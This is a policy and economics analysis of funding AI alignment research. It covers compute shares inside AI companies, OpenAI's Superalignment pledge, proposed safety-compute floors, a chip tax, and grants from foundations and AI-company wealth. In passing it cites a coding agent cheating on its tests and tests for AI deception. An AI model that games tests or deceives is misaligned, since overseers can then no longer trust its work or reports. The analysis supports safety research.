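Failing to warn can damage credibility more than a false alarm. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* reports that people later judged the 1976 evacuation around the La Soufrière volcano justified, although no major eruption followed, while officials who failed to warn before eruptions in Colombia, Japan and New Zealand faced lasting criticism. It also finds that trust suffers most when people take an alert as a yes-or-no prediction.

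A useful warning about AI needs a defined event, a date and a probability. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction. That estimate has no date, so a year passing without extinction can't count against it. The title *AI 2027* gives a year but no probability, and many people will remember only the year.

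How much trust people lose by raising a false alarm also depends on what they asked for. If a warning about 2027 leads companies to build better tests for deception, the tests will still be useful in 2035. But voters will blame the people who raised the alarm if a government shuts down an industry at their request and the predicted danger never appears.

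## Moving computing power to safety inside AI companies

AI companies could act on the warnings by moving some of their chips from capability research to safety. They wouldn't need new buildings or contracts, and they could move the chips back if the danger proved smaller than they feared. The hard part is making sure the chips really move. OpenAI made a prominent promise of this kind in 2023 and, according to press reports, didn't keep it.

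### Two earlier benchmarks

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged that over four years it would devote 20% of the compute it had secured so far to aligning superintelligent AI. It gave the work to a new team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Less than a year later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the company had never delivered. According to Quartz's summary, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, the team never came close to 20%, and OpenAI disbanded it after Sutskever and Leike resigned. The New Yorker later put the team's share at about 1 to 2%, on the oldest hardware, according to the newsletter Tech Brew.

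The pledge was also vague. One of the sources said OpenAI never settled whether the team would get 20% in each of the four years or 5%. Either percentage referred to the compute OpenAI had in 2023, so the team's share of the total would shrink as the company grew. If a company starts with 100 units of compute and doubles that every year, it has 800 units in the fourth year, when 20 units for safety is 2.5% of the total and 5 units is 0.6%. A company could therefore fully keep such a promise and still end up with a tiny safety share. That doesn't excuse OpenAI, which disbanded the team within a year.

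In a 2024 article in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and co-authors called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes. Safety funding set as a share of the research budget grows with the company, but it is a smaller share of everything the company does. If a company uses 45% of its compute for customers and 55% for research of all kinds, a third of its research compute is about 18% of the total. On the same basis, Anthropic's 6% would be about 3% of the total.

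Compute isn't a perfect measure of effort. Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less of it than training frontier models does, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. A company with a high quota and few good ideas could therefore fill the quota with wasteful experiments. Compute will become a better measure if AI agents take over more of the research, because it will then run the researchers as well as their experiments.

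### The AI Futures Project's compute floors

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) proposes a more detailed plan. Under the plan, the US government would require each frontier company to use at least 70% of its compute for serving outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. Capability research would get the rest. The table compares this split with the one Gan uses as his starting point.

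| Use of compute | Gan's starting point | AI Futures Project's floors |
|---|---|---|
| Outside customers | 45% | At least 70% |
| Safety research | 5% | At least 25% |
| Capability research | 50% | At most 5% |

A company that moved from the first split to the second would take compute only from capability research. It would have more compute to sell, so it could keep earning money.

The group would start the safety floor near 5%, low enough that little would go wrong if companies in effect used all of it for capabilities. Officials would adjust the rules until the work produced safety progress without too much capability progress, and only then raise the floor to 25%. A company could also meet its obligation by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits, which would help researchers who can't afford large experiments.

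A company could get around the floor for customers by letting an outside firm use its models to produce training data, counting that firm as a customer, and then buying the data. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customers' conversations.

Fixed floors apply equally to every frontier company, so officials can't easily use them to punish one they dislike. A false report about compute is also easier to prove than a biased judgment about risk. The group would still prefer a ceiling on risk if regulators could run one competently.

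### Publishing instead of classifying

A regulator who enforces a safety floor would normally have to decide which research counts as safety. For example, training a coding agent to stop cheating on its tests makes it more honest, but it also makes the agent finish more real work, so the project is both safety and capability research. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be mixed like this, and a company will always know more about its own projects than a regulator does.

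Publication is meant to make that decision unnecessary. A company that did capability research with this compute would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Suppose a training trick costs $50 million to find, saves the company $30 million and wins it $100 million of business from rivals. If the company keeps the trick secret, it gains $80 million after costs. If it has to publish and the rivals copy the trick, it loses $20 million, so it has no reason to use this compute for the work. Publication wouldn't deter all capability research, though. If the trick saved $60 million, the company would come out $10 million ahead even after publishing.

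A company that could wait six months before publishing might keep most of its advantage, since companies release new models every few months.

Under the proposal, auditors would have a simpler job than classifying research, but they would still need to work inside the company with a privileged employee's access and see the complete records of the safety workloads. By default, the company would publish the results of every workload and all the code, apart from approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask the auditors for permission to withhold more, and the auditors would ensure that any capability progress still became public.

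Outside monitoring can't replace that access. Gan cites research finding that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, and that chip monitoring can check whether large training runs follow rules. Neither method can show whether a training run is for safety or capabilities.

Companies don't yet keep the accounts that an audit would need. According to Gan, Anthropic plans its compute as a single pool rather than assessing it workload by workload, and the company's 6% estimate relied on best-effort labels. However, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publicly report three things, including compute allocation, and promises that evaluators from several outside organisations will monitor this allocation from inside Anthropic. In the White House accord of September 2026, six AI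 and chip companies agreed to have independent auditors assess their controls, but the accord doesn't set an amount of compute for safety.

### How secrecy limits publication

A company that has to publish its safety experiments will want to keep its most valuable code out of them. Its researchers might then work on older or simplified systems, and their findings might not apply to the models people use. For example, one of the leading methods that Anthropic's agents found in small experiments made almost no difference when researchers tried it with the company's production systems.

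The pressure for secrecy can be strong. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's study, explaining that it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate reason, and many people who worry about an AI race would share it, but it could also justify withholding much of the research done under a safety floor.

METR's arrangement also suggests a partial remedy. METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted information. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A company could attach a similar list to its safety research, so that readers would at least know what was missing. This won't always work, because METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what had been redacted.

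The AI Futures Project thinks another design is competitive with its own. Companies would keep the research private. Auditors would check that it was safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by using any capability insights in its best models. Regulators would then adjust the floor based on that gain. Researchers could work on production systems, but auditors would again have to make the difficult judgments that publication avoids. It may work best to publish most research and use private audits for experiments that need production code.

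### Relabelling old work

The easiest way to meet a minimum safety share is to relabel existing projects as safety work. The hypothetical company that raised its safety share from 6% to 16% by counting instruction-following training could meet a 12% target without moving any computing power.

Publication discourages a company from renaming other work as safety work if that work contains valuable secrets, but the company loses nothing by renaming work it would have published anyway. Auditors could catch some of this renaming by applying the new labels to earlier months. If a company reports that safety now gets 12% of its compute, and the share was already 12% last year under the new definition, it hasn't redirected anything.

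Outside evaluators could also check whether capability research's share of compute has shrunk. When safety gets a larger share of a company's chips, some other use must get a smaller one. If every capability project has the same share after the supposed shift, the extra safety compute either came from the share used to serve customers or does not exist.

### How much a cut slows capability research

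Honest safety research can also advance capabilities, and how much this matters depends on how strongly capability research responds to compute. Gan's model gives the pace of capability research as

pace = φ(F) × (x × K)^½

Here K is the company's total compute, x is the share that goes to capability research, and φ(F) is how productive that research is when models are at capability level F. φ(F) rises with F because better models speed up the research. The exponent of ½ is an assumption, and it means that halving the research share slows research to about 71% of its original pace (√0.5 ≈ 0.71) instead of 50%.

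In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months and the takeoff period lasts 18 months at full speed. Under the square-root rule, research capacity doubles every 12 months. The total capacity a company needs to finish is proportional to 2^(18/12) − 1, or about 1.83. A company that halves its research share finishes in month t, where

0.71 × (2^(t/12) − 1) = 1.83

This gives t ≈ 22.1, a delay of about four months. The delay would be 7.5 months if compute didn't grow. Growth shortens it because the slower company does more of its research later, when it has more chips.

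The same equation gives a rough estimate of the effect of the AI Futures Project's floors. Cutting capability research from 50% to 5% of compute lowers the pace to 32%, and the takeoff period then ends in about month 33.

Spillovers from safety research into capabilities would reduce the time gained. The AI Futures Project assumes that the 25% of compute it allots to safety would advance capabilities as much as another 5% spent on capability research. A company would then have the equivalent of 10% in capability research, and the takeoff period would end in about month 28. So a spillover of only one-fifth would cancel about 5 of the 15 months gained.

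Publication could increase the spillover. If three companies published equally useful results that didn't overlap, each could learn from all three, and the equivalent of 5% would become 15%. The takeoff period would then end in about month 24. Real results would overlap, so 15% is an upper limit, but a rule that forces companies to publish their capability progress would still spread that progress among them.

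Spillovers matter much less when a company makes a modest change. Suppose safety grows from 5% to 15% of compute while capability research keeps 50%. If a fifth of the added safety compute also advances capabilities, the effect is equivalent to raising capability research from 50% to 52%. In one of Gan's cases, raising the safety share to 14.5% reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58.1% without spillovers and to 58.7% with them.

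### Whether customers or capability research should pay

The AI Futures Project would take all the extra safety compute from capability research. Gan asks whether it would be better to take it from customers, and compares the two options by how much danger each removes for every unit of service customers lose.

Taking compute from customers gives them less service straight away, but better models still arrive on time. Taking it from capability research delays those models. It also delays the end of the takeoff period, when capability research no longer needs its chips and customers might get them. Slower research gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also exposes the company for longer to the risks of the models it already has. In Gan's baseline, the extra time reduces danger more than the longer exposure increases it, so a percentage point of compute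 taken from capability research removes 25% more danger than one taken from customers.

Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, H, which is related to the probability of catastrophe by

P = 1 − e^(−H)

A probability of 75% corresponds to H ≈ 1.39. The table shows the effect of moving one more percentage point of compute to safety, starting from a split of 50% for capability research, 14.8% for safety and 35.2% for customers.

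| | From customers | From capability research, if customers can use the freed chips | From capability research, if they can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in cumulative hazard | 0.033 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| Services lost, in Gan's units | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Fall in hazard per unit of services lost | 0.084 | 0.062 | 0.111 |

The best source of extra compute for safety therefore depends on what happens to the chips after the takeoff period. If they can all serve customers immediately, customers' share of compute rises to 95%, and any delay in reaching that point causes a large loss. If none of them can, customers stay at 45% and delay causes little loss. The two sources are equally good when customers end up with 63.5%. Above that, the extra safety compute should come from customers' share, and below it, from capability research.

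The threshold follows from how Gan values services. Their value rises with the square root of customers' compute, so it grows by 34% when customers' share goes from 35.2% to 63.5% (√(0.635/0.352) ≈ 1.34). At that gain, the loss from delay exactly offsets the advantage of slowing research. Raising the share to 95% increases the value of services by 64%, while raising it to 45% adds only 13%.

Either case could happen. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and says that demand has historically exceeded its capacity, so customers could probably use many of the freed chips. But it also warns investors that it might be left with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs. Computers built for training might be an example.

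The 63.5% threshold also depends on the square root, which Gan chose rather than measured. If the value of extra service falls off much faster, with a fourth root instead, the threshold rises to 240%. Customers can't have more than 100% of the compute, so the compute for safety should then always come from capability research. If the value falls off more slowly, with an exponent of ¾, the threshold drops to 43%, and the compute should come from customers even when they can't use the freed chips.

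The amount of safety compute also matters, because each additional percentage point of services that customers give up hurts them more than the last. Once they give up more than about 30% of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, taking additional compute from capability research becomes less harmful, even if customers can use all the freed chips. In Gan's main results, the sacrifice is at most 11.5%, or about two months of services.

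### Why early safety compute protects more

Early safety knowledge is especially valuable in Gan's model because three-quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the rise in capability. The table compares schedules that reduce service to customers by the same total amount and keep capability research at 50%.

| Schedule | Safety's share of compute | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No extra safety | 5% throughout | 75% |
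| Constant | 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| One change | 25.8% for the first 30% of the climb in capability, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Twelve steps | More than a third at first, falling to 5% by halfway | 51.0% |

The best schedule lowers the risk by almost seven percentage points more than the constant one, without leaving customers any worse off. A company that can change its shares of computing power only once gets most of that benefit.

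The AI Futures Project's safety floor moves in the opposite direction, rising from 5% to 25%, because regulators need time to learn how to enforce it. The two plans are compatible only if regulators learn this before the takeoff period begins. The group recommends testing a safety floor of 5 to 20% now, and Gan's result strengthens the case for doing so, because a trial that starts after AI has automated software engineering would use up the most valuable months.

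Early safety work has less of an advantage if safety research becomes much more productive as models improve. Amodei's account of how much current models can teach researchers suggests that it might. In Gan's baseline, the productivity of safety research would have to more than triple during the takeoff period before the best schedule could shift toward later work. Early work also loses value if its findings stop applying to stronger models. The baseline assumes that knowledge never goes out of date, which favors research done on weaker models.

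### The assumptions behind the fall in risk

Gan's figures for the fall in risk, from 75% to 51% or from 25% to 14%, come from judgments rather than measurements. The AI Futures Project offered the 75% "for the sake of example" while stressing its uncertainty. Gan's assumption that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk to 40% is based on the same example.

Under that judgment, the best customer-funded schedule leaves a 51% chance of catastrophe. The chance would be 58% if the pause lowered the risk only to 50%, and 43% if it lowered the risk to 30%.

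The benefit nearly disappears if safety research is much less productive than Gan assumes. In his baseline, raising the safety share to 14.5% throughout increases the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 25% to 42%. If safety research is a quarter as productive and the underlying dangers are the same, that chance increases only from 2% to 3%.

Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, perhaps because an AI that is still under control can help align its successors. If the danger from the most capable models persists afterward and fades only as safety knowledge grows, the chance of catastrophe stays above 99% even with the extra safety compute.

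The comparison between the two sources of compute depends less on the size of the risk. The threshold stays at 63.5% whether the initial chance of catastrophe is 5% or 90%, because scaling the risk affects both sources equally. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is could therefore still agree on which source should supply the compute for a given amount of extra safety.

Gan finds that spillovers, where safety work also improves models, are the most important thing to learn about before setting a fixed safety share. He tests 13 versions of how safety research might work. In the ten without spillovers, a share chosen in advance leaves the risk at most 0.28 percentage points higher than the best share chosen with full knowledge. With spillovers, the gap can reach 5.9 points even at the smallest budget he tests. The gap is larger because spillovers make up for some of what customers lose,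 so a regulator who knew about them could have required more safety work. Auditors who measured spillovers would help regulators set the floor as well as enforce it.

### What Anthropic's accounts imply

Gan calculates from the accounts in Anthropic's prospectus that at most 27% of the company's compute spending went to serving paying customers in the first half of 2026, down from at most 38% in 2025. At least 73% went to research, model development, internal use and free users. That is at least $6.5 billion of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in those six months.

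The 73% matters because Gan finds that once capability research takes more than 64% of a company's compute, extra safety compute should come from capability research, however many freed chips customers could use. This limit applies to capability research during the takeoff period and is separate from the 63.5% threshold, which concerns customers afterward. When capability research is that large, losing a percentage point of compute barely slows it. Gan concludes that, on Anthropic's 2026 accounts, extra safety compute should come from capability research and not from customers who already want more than the company can supply.

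The conclusion is less certain than the accounting because the 73% includes free users, Anthropic's internal use of its models and some safety work. If those took more than about 9% of Anthropic's compute, capability research could be below 64%. The figures also measure dollars, not computing power, and the split changes quickly. The same calculation for 2025 gives a minimum of 62% for everything except paying customers, just under the 64% limit.

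The answer may also differ between companies. Gan cites estimates that OpenAI put about three-quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 but only about half in 2025. At half, his baseline would take the safety compute from customers if they could use most of the freed chips. A single national rule about where safety compute must come from could therefore fail to suit every company, or even the same company from year to year.

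For a company like Anthropic, moving a moderate share of compute to safety would cause little delay. In Gan's model, when capability research has 65% of the compute, moving one percentage point to safety delays the end of the takeoff period by about 0.09 months. Moving five points would delay it by roughly two weeks. Anthropic already accepts some delay for safety, since its prospectus describes holding back releases so that safeguards can keep up. However, Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as showing that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

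## Moving money from governments, foundations and investors

Governments, foundations and investors can pay for alignment research without waiting for AI companies to agree to slow down. On paper they control far more money than the field could use, but most of it isn't available yet, and much of it depends on the price of AI shares.

### Government grants

The British government's AISI launched a grant programme called the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. Further partners have since raised the total to £27 million, or about $36 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, invited 101 applicants to write full proposals, helped them improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60 after expert review. The winners include economists who study how rules and incentives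 could keep AI systems under control, and two Stanford researchers who want to make the results of training easier to predict. If the whole £27 million went to these 60 projects, each would get £450,000 on average. AISI announced the awards less than a year after the launch, which is quick for a public body.

Part of this money comes from the AI companies. Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and Microsoft are partners, and OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says no single organisation can ensure that AGI is safe. AISI ran the selection, so the research can still be independent, but the programme would shrink if the companies didn't give again.

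The United States is putting much larger sums into using AI for science. Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the money will come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, while total federal research funding is set to decline in 2027. The money is meant to help scientists use AI rather than to make AI safer. One per cent of it would be $50 million, more than the Alignment Project's total funding.

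Even if Congress earmarked that 1%, researchers might wait a long time for it. Lawmakers have asked the White House about nearly $1 billion in held-up National Science Foundation grants. A proposed rule would also let political appointees, instead of peer reviewers, choose which proposals to fund. That could make it risky to rely on American grants for a ten-year research programme.

### A tax on AI chips

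Jones's suggested tax on AI chips would give safety research its own source of public money. The government would collect a percentage of chip makers' sales, and a research agency would award the money as grants. A 1% tax would raise $1 billion for every $100 billion of chip sales, or slightly less if the tax led buyers to purchase fewer chips.

The company that pays the tax to the government may not be the one that bears the cost. In a competitive market, the share that falls on buyers is

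e_s / (e_s + e_d)

Here e_s is the percentage by which supply grows when the price rises by 1%, and e_d is the percentage by which purchases fall. Suppose e_d is 1. While chip factories are full, e_s might be 0.5, so buyers would bear a third of the tax and chip makers the rest. Over several years, as chip makers adjust their production, e_s might rise to 3, and buyers would bear three-quarters. These values are invented, and the formula is only a rough guide when one seller dominates the market, as Nvidia does. The buyers are mostly cloud and AI companies, which would pass some of the cost on to their customers and take the rest out of profits.

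Safety researchers use the same chips, so they would pay the tax as well unless they could claim it back. Companies might also put their new data centres in countries without the tax.

Even a successful tax on AI might not help alignment. The Asset argues for an earmarked AI tax, comparing it to the American gasoline tax that pays for highways, and lists safety research among the possible uses, along with power grids, worker training and mental health. A bill in the House of Representatives would tax AI companies on their revenue or on tokens, the units of text that models process, but Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that the proceeds would go to jobs if AI causes mass unemployment. A chip tax is a plan for a long window, because Congress would have to pass it, the government would have to collect it, and an agency would have to hire people to give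 the money away.

A tax credit would work sooner because the companies would do the spending themselves. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a 25% credit on AI security research (Axios, 2025). To qualify, a company would have to spend more than in the previous year and publish its findings. The group's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025) cites OpenAI's disbanded Superalignment team as a sign that commercial pressure crowds out safety. *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Eyal and Arbel, 2025) also supports using tax policy to raise safety investment.

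The proposal's weak point is its comparison with the previous year. Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold a year, so its safety spending would easily exceed the previous year's even if the safety share stayed at 6%. Taxpayers would then pay for something the company was going to do anyway. A credit for raising the safety share would avoid this, but it would also reward companies for relabelling old work.

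### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, the largest foundation in the field, can move money much faster than a legislature. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

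The total for 2026 is close to the middle estimate for Anthropic's safety compute, $1.2 billion a year, but the two aren't directly comparable because many of the commitments cover several years. For example, Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, is due to get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI $68 million over three.

A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs the approval of only one person besides the investigator. The foundation approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. He is founding an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Such speed makes mistakes more likely. The foundation still expects to keep refusing many good proposals. Its main donor, Good Ventures, also turns down some grants that the staff consider outstanding, and Coefficient Giving looks for other funders for those.

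### The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's shareholders

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is far richer. It had about $167 billion at the end of 2025, more than any other American charity, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes The New York Times. Nearly all of it was OpenAI shares or rights to them. The foundation awarded about $41 million in grants that year, or 0.025% of its assets.

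It has since sped up. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that in the eight months to December 2026 the foundation approved $1 billion in grant commitments and paid out several hundred million. Only some of that is for AI safety. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, the foundation's chair, Taylor, lists life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. AI resilience covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people, and the safety of AI models.

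Zaremba, who heads that programme, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants. An even split would give model safety about $33 million, roughly equal to the Alignment Project's funding. Zaremba recalls that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, and says the foundation now considers that only part of what is needed. The foundation has also promised $25 billion for resilience and curing diseases, without a deadline.

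Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026, at $83 each. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three pools of charitable money linked to the company:

- Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares into its Public Benefit Fund. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, and it has no timetable for giving the money away.
- Employees have pledged shares, which Anthropic matches with up to three of its own for each one. Most holders can't sell for up to 180 days, which would be mid-May 2027. Many use donor-advised funds, charitable accounts with no annual payout requirement.
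- The seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares. They may have to wait up to a year to sell most of them, and Anthropic's prospectus calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

The table keeps promises apart from money that has moved.

| Source | Amount | How far the money has got | Part for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Committed to recipients, often over several years | All, including security and field-building |
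| OpenAI Foundation, assets at end of 2025 | $167 billion | Held in OpenAI shares and rights to shares | Undecided |
| OpenAI Foundation, eight months to December 2026 | $1 billion | Committed, with several hundred million paid | A minor part |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | Transferred to a company Anthropic owns | Undecided |
| Anthropic's employees | $23 billion, plus $53 billion in matching shares, at $95 a share | Pledged | Each donor decides |
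| Anthropic's founders | $112 billion at $83 a share | Pledged, revocable | Undecided |

Little of the Anthropic money is certain to reach alignment. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) traces the pledge to an essay in which Amodei worried about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". A donor with that worry might sensibly give to poor people instead. Anthropic's own recent gifts include $50 million for nonprofits around San Francisco, $200 million for work on AI and jobs, and $150 million for a fellowship that helps nonprofits use AI.

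Timing is another problem, because if the AI Futures Project's 2027 forecast is right, much of the founders' money could become available only after AI has overtaken the best human researchers.

### The $160 million grant to Resolution

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far went to Resolution, a new nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving. Resolution gets a base of $108 million and up to $52 million more, depending on how well it hires and how much compute it needs. The base includes a small budget for grants to other researchers. Six weeks passed between the first conversation and the confirmation. In the earlier worked example, a decision that quick would shorten a 45-month programme to about 40 months.

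Irving's group thinks that experimental work inside AI companies is unlikely to give anyone strong grounds for confidence before a superintelligent system is trained. Resolution therefore backs several lines of theory and experiment, any of which could fail, in the hope that one success would provide those grounds. It would also count learning why alignment is hard as a result.

It plans to automate much of the research, and expects theory to suit AI agents because there are more ways to check theoretical work than work aimed at raising a test score. For example, a computer can check every step of a formal proof, which would reduce the expensive human checking that limits other automated research. Even when a proof is correct, somebody still has to judge whether its assumptions hold for real models.

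Making the $52 million conditional is a sensible precaution. A well-funded organisation can stay small, as Safe Superintelligence has, and a funder who pays everything at the start can't respond if hiring goes slowly. But Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far, and Resolution would be in trouble if the foundation changed its mind or ran short of money.

Resolution says the grant will put rigorous research on a "(closer to) even footing" with the leading companies, but the gap will still be large. On the middle estimate, Anthropic's safety teams use $160 million of computing in about seven weeks. Resolution plans no large training runs, and it will pay well by nonprofit standards but will not match the shares that companies offer.

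### Too few people and too little compute

In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (March 2026), Hazell guessed that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants full-time. He had just left Coefficient Giving, where he regularly saw promising proposals wait too long or fail because nobody had time to examine them. Coefficient Giving also says that staff time is its main constraint.

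Suppose 50 such people each handle ten grants a year. To give away $1 billion, their grants would have to average $2 million. If the new AI fortunes raised the total to $5 billion, the average would have to be $10 million. Larger grants save the evaluators' time, but few researchers can run an organisation that spends such sums well. MATS started in 2019 with a $250,000 grant and five fellows, and took years to reach cohorts of about 100.

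Funders disagree about whether evaluators or excellent projects are scarcer. Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants at Open Philanthropy before it became Coefficient Giving, agreed that it had too few evaluators. But when his team looked for opportunities it had missed, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. Hazell answers that good evaluators create projects by finding founders and suggesting ideas. Both could be right, and hiring evaluators who can do that would ease both shortages.

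They also disagree about how long to wait. Coefficient Giving thinks money received today is worth more than money received in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. Its view on saving for the intelligence explosion is therefore closer to Manifund's than to MacAskill's. Kumar Garg, who matches donors with scientific projects, is cautious about the coming donations. "Deploying philanthropic capital is hard," he told Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

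Researchers outside the companies are also short of compute. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers them credits worth up to $50,000 for work on models that anyone can download. Anthropic's safety teams use that much in about 22 minutes. Such credits are still useful because small experiments can be cheap, as Anthropic's automated researchers showed. But they can't pay for tests on the largest models, and outsiders can't buy access to an unreleased model if the company refuses.

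### What a fall in AI shares would do

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but only if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Anthropic has now gone public, and the estimated value of its fund and its employees' pledges fell from $156 billion to $144 billion within days as its share price slipped.

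A large fall in AI share prices could cut safety funding while lengthening the window for redirecting investment. For example, a foundation with $20 billion in AI shares and $5 billion in other investments that gives away 5% of its wealth each year would give $1.25 billion a year. If AI shares lost 70% of their value, it would have $11 billion left and give $0.55 billion a year. The same crash would make it harder for AI companies to raise money for chips, so capabilities would advance more slowly. If this extended the window from three years to eight, and the foundation's wealth otherwise stayed constant, it would give $4.4 billion over the longer window. That is only 17% more than the $3.75 billion it would have given over the shorter one, although the window would be nearly three times as long.

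The longer window would probably still be good news, because slow research would have time to finish. But the sudden cut would do damage, because organisations that had hired for a budget of $1.25 billion would have to dismiss people, and some of them would take jobs in capability research and stay there.

Donors can protect their grantees by selling some AI shares early. If the foundation had moved half of its AI shares into other investments before the crash, it would have $18 billion afterwards and give $0.9 billion a year. It could also pay for several years of a project upfront. One reason to keep some AI shares is that they do best when AI advances quickly and the danger is nearest, but money that arrives during a boom may come too late to hire anyone. Like AI shares, a chip tax would be a less steady source of grants than general taxation, because its revenue would fall along with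 chip sales.

Depending on AI fortunes can also create conflicts of interest. Redwood, which helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, is funded by Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's founders, Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, were early investors in Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. The couple moved their stake to a nonprofit in early 2025 so they wouldn't profit from it, according to *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026), which quotes The New York Times. Their spokesman wouldn't name the nonprofit.

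### What shareholders and lenders can require

Shareholders can usually pressure a company by electing directors, voting on proposals or threatening to sell. At Anthropic, outsiders have little power to elect directors or pass proposals. The founders hold a majority of the votes on most matters, and Sataua notes that a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can appoint a majority of the board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes this arrangement and Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation. Both also protect safety spending from investors who want higher profits.

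Investors could have refused to buy new shares unless Anthropic promised a minimum safety share. But they had little bargaining power, because demand was strong enough for Anthropic to price the shares above its advertised range and raise $81.3 billion.

Moskovitz's experience in 2026 suggests that even a friendly early investor may have little influence over a company. He had been a board observer at Anthropic, which let him attend meetings but not vote. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he told The New York Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that the company and everyone else at the frontier should slow down. He was complaining about the pace of development, not the safety budget, but he probably could not have forced a change in either.

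Lenders can influence a company by writing conditions into its loans. A lender could demand independent audits, prompt reports of incidents or a minimum safety share, and could ask for its money back if the company broke the agreement. Lenders also have more reason than shareholders to dislike gambles. Suppose a company worth $100 billion owes $40 billion and can take a risk that is equally likely to raise its value to $220 billion or cut it to zero. Taking the risk would raise the expected value of the shareholders' stake from $60 billion to $90 billion, but cut the lenders' expected repayment from $40 billion to $20 billion. Lenders will still care only about dangers that threaten repayment, and a company that dislikes their conditions can look for another lender.

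The OpenAI Foundation is the investor best placed to insist on more safety spending, because it controls OpenAI and held about 26% of the company in October 2025. It could direct OpenAI to give safety a fixed share of its compute, which might do more for alignment than the foundation's grants. But if investors disliked the decision and the foundation's stake fell 10% in value, it would lose about $17 billion, roughly 400 times what it gave away in 2025.

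## Slowing capability research to gain time

If alignment research can't finish before transformative AI arrives, companies and governments could try to delay the AI. This would lengthen the window instead of shortening the lead time. If a slowdown adds g years to the window, the risk of being too late becomes

P(W + g < L)

In the earlier example, the window was equally likely to be 1, 3, 5 or 10 years. A research programme that needs three and a half years has a one in two chance of finishing late. If a slowdown adds a year to the window, that chance falls to one in four. The gain is smaller if the programme relies on AI systems to do the research, because a slowdown also delays the better models it would use.

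### How much time the proposals seek

The employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July 2026 asked the American government only to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down later. Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they didn't ask any company to slow down at the time. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz reprints a rough count that put the signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's.

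The letter's request was modest enough that people with very different views could sign it. One OpenAI researcher wrote that companies must coordinate to slow down if humanity is to survive, while a colleague said he wasn't in favour of stopping. The letter is therefore good evidence that many insiders are worried, but weak evidence that they would agree on a slowdown.

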